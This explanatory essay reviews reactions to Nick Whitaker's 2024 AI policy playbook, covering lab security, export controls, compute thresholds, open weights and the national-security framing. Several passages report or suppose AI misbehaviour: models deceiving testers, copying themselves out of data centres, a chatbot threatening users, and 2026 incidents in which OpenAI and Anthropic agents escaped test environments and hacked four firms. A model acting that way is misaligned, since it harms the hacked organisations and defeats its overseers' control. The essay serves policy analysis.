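# Reactions to Nick Whitaker's "A Playbook for AI Policy"

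## What did the playbook propose, and who responded?

*A Playbook for AI Policy*, by Nick Whitaker, is a report on how the United States should govern artificial intelligence. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, published it in July 2024, about four months before the presidential election, and Whitaker wrote it for whichever administration came next. He asks the federal government to help the American AI industry with energy, visas and chip factories, to make the leading laboratories protect their work from spies, and to test the largest models for dangerous abilities. He wants very little regulation beyond that.

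Whitaker is a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a former technology and security policy fellow at the RAND Corporation, and a founder and editor of *Works in Progress*, a magazine about economic growth and technology, according to the institute's page *Nick Whitaker*. By November 2024 he was also chief operating officer of an AI investment fund in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to his interviewer on the Center for AI Policy's podcast *Nick Whitaker on AI Policy Principles*. That job is relevant when weighing his case for supporting the industry.

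Politicians had many ideas about AI at the time but had turned few into law. Whitaker cites a count of more than 680 AI bills that state and federal lawmakers had introduced by April 2024, and he thinks many of these efforts were misplaced and too broad. President Biden had issued a long executive order on AI in October 2023. Donald Trump, then campaigning to replace him, had called AI "the most dangerous thing out there".

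The first half of the playbook is a primer. Its main premise, on which the policy half depends, is that AI will probably keep improving fast. Whitaker bases this on scaling laws, the finding that researchers can forecast how much better language models will get at predicting text as developers add size, data and computing power. As an example of what such growth can bring, he cites OpenAI's bar exam scores, which rose from the 10th percentile of human test-takers with GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the 90th with GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks it very possible that within five years AI agents will do the work of a remote employee for weeks at a time, and he sees no particular reason for progress to stop at the human level. He concedes in an endnote that the scaling trend could break or that developers could run short of data.

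### Two aims and four principles

Whitaker states two goals and says they are in tension. One is to keep the American lead in AI by supporting the laboratories and removing bottlenecks. The other is to stop AI companies from compromising national security and public safety. In his account, the country needs these companies to move quickly, but a careless laboratory could let a rival government steal its methods, or could release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

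Where the goals conflict, Whitaker seems to give priority to keeping the lead. "There is no responsible approach to AI that allows our adversaries to win," he writes, with China foremost among the adversaries. On the podcast, he connected the two goals in a way the playbook does not spell out. He said that a country comfortably ahead has time to be careful, while one in a close race may neglect the problem of controlling what it builds.

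The playbook groups its recommendations under four principles. The first is that the United States must retain and extend its lead, and the most detailed proposal under it concerns immigration. The government issues slightly more than 80,000 green cards a year in the two main categories for highly skilled workers, including those for their spouses and children, and no more than 7% can go to nationals of any one country. In 2023, an Indian applicant with an advanced degree faced a projected wait of 150 years. Whitaker wants Congress to exempt leading researchers in critical technologies from these caps, with security vetting for applicants from adversary countries. He also wants the country to produce more electricity. Training one state-of-the-art model took an estimated 100 megawatts of constant power in 2024, and he extrapolates to 100 gigawatts in 2030, which by his figures is a quarter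 of current US production. He therefore calls for deregulating energy of every kind. He would also exempt new chip factories from the environmental reviews that federal subsidies trigger.

The second principle is protection against AI-powered threats from hostile states, groups and individuals. The central measure is testing the largest models. Whitaker also proposes that companies that make DNA to order screen their customers and the sequences they request, because someone who learned from an AI system how to design a pathogen would still need a supplier for the material. He would require this screening through conditions on federal research funding and government purchasing.

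The third principle is that the government must build "state capacity", meaning its own ability to understand, test and use AI. Whitaker wants far more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology and for the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body within it that tests advanced models. The Commerce Department renamed the latter the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. His benchmark is Britain, which was spending about £100 million a year on its equivalent. He would also pay AI specialists in government at least 30% above the ordinary federal scale.

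The fourth principle is the protection of human integrity and dignity. Whitaker proposes a federal ban on nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes and a requirement that candidates disclose their use of AI in political advertising. On jobs, he recommends only that the White House commission a yearly report, because he considers the effects too uncertain for anything stronger. None of these measures serves either of his two main goals, and he presents them as exceptions for "acute" harms.

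### Which systems get scrutiny

Most AI software falls outside the playbook's controls, because Whitaker separates "narrow" from "broadly capable" systems. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as finding breast cancer in scans, translating or playing chess. He regards these systems as a continuation of ordinary software and would leave them mostly unregulated. Existing regulators can deal with those that give medical, legal or financial advice, if necessary. A broadly capable system, such as a large language model, can write code, edit a paper and play a game, even though its developer did not build it specifically for any of those tasks.

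Whitaker reserves scrutiny for advanced general-purpose systems, and for advanced narrow ones that have a military or intelligence purpose or could be turned into weapons. The argument for scrutinizing general-purpose systems is that developers don't know what a new one can do until they test it. GPT-4 played chess much better than OpenAI had expected, which was harmless, but a similar surprise in weapons design would be harmful.

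Whitaker lists protein folding among the narrow uses of AI, but biology is one of the fields where a specialised tool might be dangerous. Jakub Kraus, who interviewed him for the Center for AI Policy, raised the possibility that biological design tools could make a bioweapon more precisely targeted. The clause about narrow systems that could become weapons covers such a tool in principle, but somebody would have to notice the tool first. The playbook's main trigger, which is based on the size of a training run, could miss a small specialised model.

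That tripwire is a *compute threshold*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a model gets extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations, and Biden's order had one of 10^26, ten times higher. Whitaker would keep the American figure. Counting operations is useful because a developer can do it before training is finished, when nobody can yet measure what the model can do. Whitaker has in mind *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In July 2024 that meant OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

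A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Some developers release models with *open weights*, which anybody can download, run and alter. Whitaker calls this open-sourcing. In an experiment he cites, researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. He did not think this was a serious problem yet, because models were still too weak to help much with weapons of mass destruction, but he expected that to change. *Algorithmic secrets* are the unpublished methods that let a laboratory train a better model with the same computing power. Whitaker considers them more valuable than weights, because a thief who takes the weights gets only one model but could use the methods to train stronger ones.

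*Export controls* are limits on sending sensitive goods, software or knowledge abroad. In the United States, the State Department controls weapons and military technology, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls "dual-use" technology, which is sold mainly to civilians but also has defence applications. Whitaker preferred to work through BIS because the military rules allow only US persons to work on controlled technology, and AI laboratories depend on foreign researchers. Chinese companies can also use American chips and models without a physical shipment, by renting the chips over the internet or downloading models with open weights, and he found it unclear whether BIS had power over either.

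*Loss of control* is a different danger, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct, even if no foreign enemy or criminal is involved. Whitaker touches on it in several places. He warns that the usual way of shaping a model's behaviour, having people grade its answers, will fail once the answers are too sophisticated for people to judge. He also wants testers to check whether a model could "survive and spread" by itself. The main point of dispute became whether he gave this danger enough weight.

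### The link to "Situational Awareness"

Some of this had already appeared in a more famous document, *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay on the coming decade of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, released it on 4 June. Its best-known claim is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across complex knowledge work, could arrive by 2027.

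The playbook cites Aschenbrenner's essay three times, for a table of exam scores, for the weak cybersecurity of AI laboratories and for a projection of electricity demand. Aschenbrenner, in turn, thanks Whitaker in the essay's opening pages for "publishing help". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and worries a great deal about human extinction, went further and told his readers that Whitaker had written the playbook in consultation with Aschenbrenner. One admirer of the newsletter then described the policies as coming from both men.

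The playbook names Whitaker as its only author and has no acknowledgements, so it does not settle the matter. Mowshowitz gave no source for the consultation, but it is plausible, since Whitaker had helped to get the essay published only weeks before. The citations and the thanks establish a connection but do not make Aschenbrenner a co-author.

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) responds to Aschenbrenner rather than Whitaker, questioning the assumptions behind a 2027 arrival date for general intelligence. Whitaker reports that the heads of the leading laboratories expect something like general intelligence before the end of the decade, but his recommendations do not depend on a specific year. He argues that if progress is slower than predicted, his measures will have done little to hamper the industry.

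### The direct responses

Few people responded directly to the playbook in public. Several of the known pieces about it are interviews in which Whitaker explained the report, and only one is an extended critique.

That critique is one item in "AI #75", a very long weekly round-up that Mowshowitz published in his newsletter around the start of August 2024. He had clearly read the report with care. He went through its principles, quoted its paragraphs on export controls at length and compared its testing proposal with a bill then before the California legislature. He agreed with most of the recommendations but objected to the national-security framing around them. Much of the available evidence about how AI safety writers received the playbook is his opinion.

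The passage reached a second audience through the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and calculation, many of whom worry about AI. A user called Phib reproduced it there soon after the newsletter came out, in *Zvi on A Playbook for AI Policy at the Manhattan Institute*. In a short introduction, Phib predicts that national security will become a larger and perhaps dominant influence on AI policy, and directs readers to a critique of Aschenbrenner. The post does not seem to have started a debate, since the only comment is a summary that the forum's staff generated automatically.

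Mowshowitz also noted, with some surprise, that the economist Tyler Cowen had linked to the playbook even though it calls for government oversight of frontier training, which Cowen otherwise opposes. The link is weak evidence that Cowen agreed with the playbook. He also runs Emergent Ventures, a grant programme that has funded *Works in Progress*, so he had reason to notice Whitaker's work whether or not he agreed with this paper.

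Two conservative institutions interviewed Whitaker. Michaela Estruth spoke to him on 31 July 2024 for *Nick Whitaker* (2024), an episode on WRFH, the radio station of Hillsdale College in Michigan. The station's description of the episode repeats the opening of the Manhattan Institute's press release, *A Playbook for AI Policy*, almost word for word. Jordan McGillis followed on 15 August with *The Present and Future of AI Policy* in *City Journal*, the Manhattan Institute's own magazine. The interviews show that the report got some attention on the right, but not whether conservatives with no connection to the institute found it persuasive.

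The last items date from late November 2024, after Trump had won the election. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety legislation, released Kraus's podcast that week. Kraus asked hard questions, including what would happen once the United States had won the race and how long any lead could last. The group also published a companion article on 27 November, *A Playbook for AI* (2024), which summarizes the conversation and comments on the four principles. Its writer called the security proposals solid but doubted that anyone yet knew how to protect human dignity in practice. The writer was more worried about the AI Safety Institute, which existed because of Biden's executive order. The writer expected the new administration to rescind that order and said that only Congress could make the institute permanent.

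## Which proposals did AI safety writers support?

AI safety writers supported most of the proposals. Mowshowitz objected to the framing but called the core principles "remarkably good" in the passage that Phib reposted. The writer at the Center for AI Policy had few objections to the proposals on security and testing, and worried more about whether the government could carry them out. Mowshowitz focused on the rules for testing and releasing large models and discussed security only briefly, while the Center's writer covered it at more length.

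### Securing the laboratories

Whitaker puts security first among his measures for keeping the American lead. He argues that protecting algorithmic secrets would hold adversaries back more than existing chip export limits do. He thinks better chips give a developer only a marginal advantage, while stolen methods make every chip it already owns more productive at no extra cost.

Whitaker's evidence comes from computer vision. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that researchers use to measure image recognition, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every nine months. At that rate, someone who stole two years of improvements could do the same work with about 6.3 times less computing power (2^(24/9) ≈ 6.3). Whitaker writes that such a theft "could easily lead to order-of-magnitude model improvements" (tenfold), but a gain that large would take about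 30 months of secrets, so he overstates the case a little.

The true number could be quite different. Whitaker gives no rate for language models, his main concern. The calculation also assumes that the thief knows none of the methods already, and a rival only one year behind would gain a factor of about 2.5. But two years was a sensible period to choose in mid-2024. Whitaker told City Journal (2024) that the leading laboratories had published most of their research through 2022, so they had roughly two years of private methods to lose.

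Even a factor of six is well above the doubling that chip manufacturing has historically delivered every two years, and to that extent the ranking is defensible. But effective computing power is the product of chips and methods, so a rival with a tenth of an American laboratory's chips would still have only a tenth of its effective computing power after stealing all its methods. Chip controls would therefore still matter after a theft, and Whitaker does not propose to drop them.

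To protect the secrets, Whitaker wants BIS to write new export rules for companies whose AI systems have substantial military uses. The rules would have to accommodate foreign researchers and require cybersecurity at least as strict as NIST Special Publication 800-171, the federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information on non-federal computer systems, such as those of contractors and universities. BIS would consider a company's cybersecurity when granting export licences, because an export control does little to protect a system that outsiders can easily hack.

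Kraus asked on the Center for AI Policy's podcast how strict that standard is. Whitaker thought it was right for the next generation of models, and said that requirements should then rise with the models' capabilities. The next level would be the security required of contractors who build advanced weapons or nuclear submarines. After that would come security something like the Manhattan Project's, and eventually something better, since Soviet spies got into that project. He doubted that imposing the strictest rules at the outset was feasible or desirable. The opening standard looks weaker here than in the playbook, where Whitaker offers it as protection against state-sponsored hacking, because he said on the podcast that models worth a foreign government's effort to steal would need much more.

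Whitaker told Kraus that under an export rule for secrets, a laboratory's employees could not take jobs with state-affiliated companies in hostile countries, and could not publish the controlled methods or give them away. That would be a large restriction on a field that published most of its work until recently. The Center's writer repeated both points with approval and did not discuss their drawbacks.

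Whitaker told City Journal that he wanted the government to make it easier to generate power for AI training in the United States and to ask AI companies for serious security in return. Some laboratories were then considering data centres in the Middle East with partners, some of which had ties to China.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The playbook's example of a theft is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer arrested in California in March 2024. "This was not a James Bond criminal mastermind," Whitaker told City Journal. Ding had pasted company documents into Apple's Notes app and saved them as PDFs.

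A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California describes the case in its announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages to a personal account. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another.

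The secrets Ding took were valuable, but they were not mainly the training methods that Whitaker worries about most. Much of the material concerned chips, so the case does little to support Whitaker's ranking of methods above chips. It is good evidence that security at a leading company was poor.

On 20 August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria upheld the trade-secret verdict, although he found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly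 $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is contesting his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four other Chinese firms.

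The sentence came more than three years after the copying and could not make the information secret again, so the outcome, if anything, strengthens the argument for prevention. Whitaker suspected that hackers were a greater danger than employees, partly because few employees have access to a lab's key secrets.

Both safety writers clearly supported defending AI laboratories, but neither tested the proposal or gave evidence that its standard would be strict enough. Mowshowitz listed it first among the principles he praised, adding only that he mostly agreed with guarding American success against "expropriation by our enemies". The Center for AI Policy's writer reasoned that leading models and the best hardware make the United States an obvious target, so the country has to invest in keeping intruders out as well as in getting ahead. The writer also thought export controls were essential for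 algorithmic secrets.

### From the threshold to export control

Mowshowitz said more about testing. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the playbook's threshold, to train a model on a computing cluster that can perform 10^20 operations a second. BIS was proposing to make owners report clusters of that size, as Kraus explained on the Center for AI Policy's podcast. At full speed, the training run would pass the playbook's threshold after about 12 days and finish after about 35.

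Under the playbook, crossing the threshold would trigger an evaluation by the developer and the US AI Safety Institute, but would not by itself restrict the model. Whitaker wants the testers to check whether the model could greatly help hostile actors do harm, help make weapons of mass destruction, assist significantly in military operations, persuade people at a superhuman level, or spread on its own.

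If they find that the model writes excellent code but helps with weapons no more than a web search would, the developer could sell it abroad or publish its weights. If they find that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and judge it a significant military asset, BIS would control its export as it does with other military technology.

Whitaker specifies a definite consequence only for models found to have military value. For models that pose other major risks, he asks for "further planning" on how to deploy them safely. He does not say whether the developer must wait for the results of this planning before releasing the model, or who settles disagreements about them.

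Whitaker would raise the threshold if models that used 10^27 operations turned out to pose too little risk, and a model at 3 × 10^26 would then no longer need testing. He describes no case for lowering it, although one seems to follow from his figures. If computing needs halve every nine months, another developer could match the 3 × 10^26 model with fewer than 10^26 operations after about 14 months, and the new model would not need testing.

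Mowshowitz thought the sequence sounded reasonable. He reasoned that an evaluation that can lead to an export ban is useful only if it happens before the developer does something irreversible. In the passage that Phib reposted, he wrote that the proposal therefore implies "some amount of prior restraint", meaning that the government could block a release in advance.

He contrasted this with California's SB 1047, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill would have made developers of very expensive models write safety plans and test the models themselves. The state's attorney general could have sued a company that released a model despite an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but no official would have had to approve the release beforehand. On this one point, the conservative think tank's plan was stricter than the bill, which prominent technology investors were fighting.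 Mowshowitz called the bill "remarkably unrestrictive". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

How much restraint the playbook implies depends on how a company releases its model. A company that offers its model over the internet can cut off foreign customers after a bad test result, and an export rule would still let it serve Americans, but nobody can take back weights once they are public.

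### Open weights

Mowshowitz also inferred that if the government bars a model's export, the developer cannot publish its weights. A Chinese company can download published weights as easily as an American one, so publishing a model amounts to exporting it free of charge. He expected China's government and companies to ignore any terms of service that forbid Chinese use. Whitaker comes close to making the same point, because he counts models "given away, via open source" among the exports that BIS should have power over. The ENFORCE Act, a bill then in Congress, aimed to give BIS that power.

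Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Whitaker's paragraphs on exports, but he seems to have been stricter about rented chips. He regarded renting American chips to companies in controlled countries as a way around the chip controls. Whitaker cites iFlytek, a Chinese company that trained models on other firms' chips in the United States. He would let such rentals continue for a while, because they kept Chinese developers dependent on American equipment and might make their progress easier to watch. He would end rentals for models that had powerful weapons capabilities or could easily be modified to have them.

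Mowshowitz asked when restrictions would need to start, and under what circumstances, if some future model would be too dangerous to publish. He called deciding this "talking price", and complained that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta publishes the Llama models, and the investor Marc Andreessen would both answer "never".

Whitaker gave a partial answer about two weeks later, though not in reply to Mowshowitz. When McGillis asked him on the City Journal podcast about restricting the flow of models to adversaries, he said, "I don't quite advocate for that." He wanted BIS to hold the power but not to use it yet, and he was "highly opposed" to current efforts to ban open models. He argued that even without its safeguards, a model gave about as much help with a chemical or biological weapon as Google did, and that the country had lived with the internet for 20 years. He said he would change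 his mind about a model that could serve as something like a weapon of mass destruction, since even the strongest defenders of gun rights do not ask for nuclear bombs to be freely available.

This is milder than the playbook's summary, where Whitaker lists restricting the flow of models to adversarial countries as one way of keeping the lead. It also sets no clear standard. The closest he comes is an endnote that suggests limiting cases in which models "radically improve" what dangerous but unsophisticated people can do, but he does not say how large an improvement would count.

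Waiting is also riskier with open weights than with chips. BIS can tighten a chip rule and stop the next shipment, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Whitaker told McGillis that he wanted the power ready in advance because the government would be slow to recognize a dangerous model. That slowness is also a reason to doubt that officials would use the power in time.

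### Smaller agreements and the means to carry them out

Mowshowitz thought it common sense to make DNA synthesis companies check their customers, and said he would add other protocols but did not name them. He also agreed that narrow AI should stay largely unregulated.

Mowshowitz noted that the research Whitaker wanted the government to fund "looks a lot like AI safety". It includes interpretability, which is working out why a model produces a given output, and scalable oversight, which is finding ways to supervise models whose work is too complex for people to judge unaided. Whitaker justifies the spending by arguing that companies neglect this research even though the whole industry would benefit from it. Mowshowitz asked whether the reason mattered if the same money paid for the same work, and thought that for now it might not.

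The playbook sets no budget for those subjects, but it does for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Biden's budget included $30 million for NAIRR. Whitaker wanted at least $100 million, rising to $1 billion within two years if the pilot succeeded.

The Center for AI Policy's writer doubted that the government had the means to do all this. "Discussion is not the same as action," the writer warned, and officials would be short of time, money and staff. Whitaker had also been concerned about money. He considered the $65 million that Biden's 2025 budget proposed for all the Commerce Department's AI programmes, including the AI Safety Institute, far too little.

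Whitaker's proposed 30% pay supplement would raise the top federal salary for an AI specialist from about $160,000 to $208,000, close to the $200,000 he gives as the private-sector average, and the lowest from $51,000 to about $66,000. He told Kraus on the Center for AI Policy's podcast that higher pay was necessary but not enough, because applicants find government hiring opaque, and that he preferred fellowships that place experts in suitable posts. The Center's writer supported letting the government experiment with hiring, where mistakes do little harm, but added that recruits would also need training to work in a slow bureaucracy.

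The Center for AI Policy's writer complained that Congress and the White House kept giving NIST new projects without the resources, and in many cases without the legal authority, to do them. That is a serious problem for the playbook's testing plan, which relies on an institute inside NIST to evaluate every model above the threshold. The writer had some hope for two bills that seemed close to passing in November 2024. The CREATE AI Act would have made NAIRR permanent, and the Future of AI Innovation Act would have done the same for the AI Safety Institute. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

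## Did the focus on national security and China leave out the greatest risks?

Mowshowitz objected to Whitaker's reasons more than to his proposals. In the passage Phib reposted, he complained that the playbook frames AI policy "entirely in nationalistic terms", with the main task being to keep America's lead and guard against its human enemies. He thought a recent editorial by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went much further in this direction.

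He thought the playbook's concern was "entirely other humans", meaning hostile governments, criminals and terrorists who use a powerful AI system as a tool. He agreed that this danger was important but thought others were greater. A model might speed up AI research so much that AI systems begin to improve themselves, or competition might push people into handing effective control to machines. Officials who look mainly for weapons abilities would miss both of these risks.

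He also thought Whitaker said too little about the stakes. The playbook's primer says that AI may soon match people at most work, but Mowshowitz thought the recommendations suited a world in which AI remains a "mere tool". Whitaker mentions "novel challenges for controlling superhuman AI systems", but Mowshowitz doubted that a newcomer would gather from this that humanity could permanently lose power over its future, or die out. He wrote that readers who already knew to look for this implication would find it, but that "the report dare not speak its name".

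He thought this made little difference to policy for now, since a limit on chip exports is the same whether it is meant to counter China or prevent extinction. But he expected the reasons to matter in later decisions, and he worried about officials adopting a plan without understanding its precautions. They might drop or weaken the protections against anything other than a rival getting strong AI first, while throwing "the accelerationist parts into overdrive". He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent and referred readers to *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg's book on American nuclear war planning.

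Mowshowitz gives no example of such a choice, but suppose an American lab finds that its strongest model sometimes deceives its testers, that fixing this would take six months, and that a Chinese rival is six months behind. Someone who mainly fears the rival will think the fix would use up the whole lead, while someone more afraid of the model will think the lead should be used for such fixes. Whitaker's podcast remark about the value of a comfortable lead puts him closer to the second view, but the playbook has no rule for when to use the lead this way.

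### What the playbook says about losing control

"Entirely other humans" is an overstatement, because Whitaker gives a short section to AI that surpasses people and explains how it could come about. A model might first learn from code that people have written, then practise by trial and error while another model grades its work. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go in two similar stages and became better than any human player. Whitaker warns that systems trained by trial and error may be more likely to develop behaviour that nobody intended. He also warns that human grading will stop working, and Mowshowitz himself praised the playbook's care on the limits of current training methods.

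Several of the recommendations also apply when no human enemy is involved. Besides the test for whether a model can "survive and spread", Whitaker wants companies to report AI incidents, including cases in which an AI system deceives its users or acts autonomously in unintended ways. His examples are mostly trivial, such as a self-driving taxi that drove away from the police and a Microsoft chatbot that professed love to some users and threatened others. But he compares the rule to a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyberattack, and he wants stricter requirements for frontier models.

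Whitaker would also have the US AI Safety Institute set standards for "scaling policies". These are public commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on how they will proceed if a new model causes problems. He cites critics who found that the policies did not clearly define how much risk a company would tolerate.

But Mowshowitz is right about the wording. Whitaker never mentions extinction, and he describes even the control of superhuman AI as "critical for national security". Mowshowitz is also right that the list of tests omits the ability to speed up AI research.

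The playbook's reliance on export control as a penalty is a further weakness, which he does not mention. If a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there, an export ban would stop the developer from selling it to a Chinese company but would not make it harder for the model to escape from a data centre in Texas. Whitaker's testers would look for loss of control, but the playbook has no settled response if they find it.

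The national-security framing probably doesn't explain the missing test for AI research. Aschenbrenner used the same framing, and he worried most about China stealing a model that could do AI research by itself. Whitaker's reasoning also supports such a test. He ranks algorithmic secrets above weights, but that ranking would no longer hold if a thief could use a stolen model to invent better training methods.

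### The evidence from 2026

By November 2026 METR, which Whitaker names as one of the most prominent testers of AI models, was reporting that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. It had also assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. A test for automated AI research therefore looked less premature than it might have in 2024. The difficulty of measuring these abilities is a problem for the whole playbook, because its restrictions on frontier models depend on testers finding dangerous abilities in time.

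In the same year, there were real cases of AI agents acting outside their developers' control. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, and three other firms. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the European inquiry in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early December the European Commission was assessing the two companies' replies, and that formal investigations could open that month.

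Hacking four companies is very far from disempowering humanity. Still, AI companies' own agents did it during testing, before any question of export arose. Whitaker's reporting rule would cover these incidents, since the agents acted autonomously in ways nobody intended. His other safeguards would have helped less. Export rules apply to models that go abroad, and his recommended cybersecurity standard is meant to keep intruders out of a laboratory's systems, but these incidents involved agents getting out.

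### Does talk of a race make cooperation harder?

Whitaker calls the path to advanced AI "the defining arms race of our time" and finds "no responsible approach" that lets America's adversaries win. He says very little about reaching agreements with rival countries, and does not propose talks with China, joint testing or limits that both countries would observe. He does note that China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a British summit in November 2023 that made safety testing part of an international agenda. He also suggests that the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Suppliers Group review their procedures, in case AI spreads the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons.

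Phib recommended *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) alongside Mowshowitz's comments. A user called GideonF published this critique on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-July. It criticizes *Situational Awareness* and does not discuss the playbook, but its main objection could apply to both. GideonF argues that when governments treat a danger to all humanity as a matter of national security, they tend to make it worse, because they compete when they need to cooperate on restraint.

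The essay relies on securitisation theory, from the field of international relations. According to the theory, an issue becomes a "security" issue when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees. Governments can then justify measures that normal politics would not allow. GideonF uses an example to show that the number of deaths does not determine what counts as a security threat. If a country builds a coal plant near its border and the pollution kills ten of its neighbour's citizens a year, nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the plant. If it fires a missile that kills five, the neighbour might seriously consider bombing the launch site.

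When a nation's survival is thought to be at stake, the usual responses are military strength and a race for supremacy. Mutual restraint is easier to defend when the threat is to humanity as a whole. GideonF counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity".

The historical evidence comes from a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears at the University of Toronto. Sears studied ten attempts to treat issues such as atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change as threats to all humanity. GideonF counts four as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. In the important failures, the great powers put their own national security first.

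The clearest failure is the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not promise to go without one until the Americans gave theirs up. GideonF thinks an agreement on superintelligence might be easier in one respect, because nobody has built it yet and neither side can be sure of winning.

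GideonF also uses the Cold War to question whether a country would ever use its lead to slow down. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and American officials later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. If officials believe that national survival depends on staying ahead, they may keep racing even when no one is close behind. This is a serious problem for Whitaker's hope that a comfortable lead would leave time for caution.

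The history is suggestive, but with only ten cases it is hard to separate the effect of how governments talked from the effect of what they stood to gain. Whatever language they used, governments may have found it easier to cooperate over the ozone layer because the chemicals that damaged it offered no military advantage. The atomic bomb offered an enormous military advantage, and AI is more like the bomb in this respect. Even the ban on biological weapons is a mixed success, since the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

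Stephen Clare made a related point in the replies to *Against Aschenbrenner*. He thought the essay neglected incentives by treating the choice as one between narratives. Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and rejected it as unstable, because each side would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that the other was about to. GideonF admitted missing that passage, but replied that the claim of instability depends on a particular theory of how states behave, and that predicting a race can help cause one. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation, but still wanted an argument that the security approach was more dangerous overall than seeking an agreement that might collapse.

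Other readers were divided. Seth Herd accepted that Aschenbrenner had not shown his conclusion to be inevitable but, though very uncertain, thought he was more likely than not right about the best course. Phib, who after reading *Situational Awareness* had believed that national security was probably the most successful path, was "a little chastened" by the essay. Phib also noticed a disagreement about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Aschenbrenner thought researchers could probably do it if a lead gave them some extra months, but someone who expects it to take decades will see much less value in a short lead. GideonF conceded that the essay would not persuade anyone confident that safety is fairly easy, cooperation very hard and an American lead the most important thing.

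The essay applies better to Whitaker's language than to most of his policies. It mainly criticizes "the Project", the government-led effort to build superintelligence that Aschenbrenner expected, and the playbook doesn't propose such an effort. GideonF allows that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of weights may be useful, and says that governments could adopt them through normal politics. Governments could also adopt the playbook's policies on visas, power plants and testing budgets that way.

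In the comments, though, GideonF was less sure about strengthening cybersecurity, arguing that if laboratories cannot keep their secrets, a country gains less by racing ahead, and a pause may become easier to agree on. This is the only argument in these discussions against stronger cybersecurity, the proposal that safety writers supported most readily. Acting on it would be risky, because the secrets would be gone even if the pause never came.

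### Who benefits from the race?

Two other critiques, neither about the playbook, examine the interests behind presenting AI as a race with China. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), published more than a year before Whitaker's report, describes how technology companies used competition with China to resist antitrust and privacy laws and to win public money. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 twelve former defence and intelligence officials signed a letter making a similar case against antitrust bills, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. Meanwhile, China was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

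One of the institute's criticisms does concern a programme that Whitaker wanted to expand: NAIRR, which is meant to give researchers computing power. The institute argued that NAIRR would have to rent that power from the same few companies whose dominance it was supposed to reduce. On that view, expanding it could subsidise the largest firms.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from spring 2026, disputes the idea that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention general intelligence or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, in response to pressing concerns about economic growth and an ageing population. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led attempt at general intelligence would require. Some Chinese companies say they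 are pursuing general intelligence, but they have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

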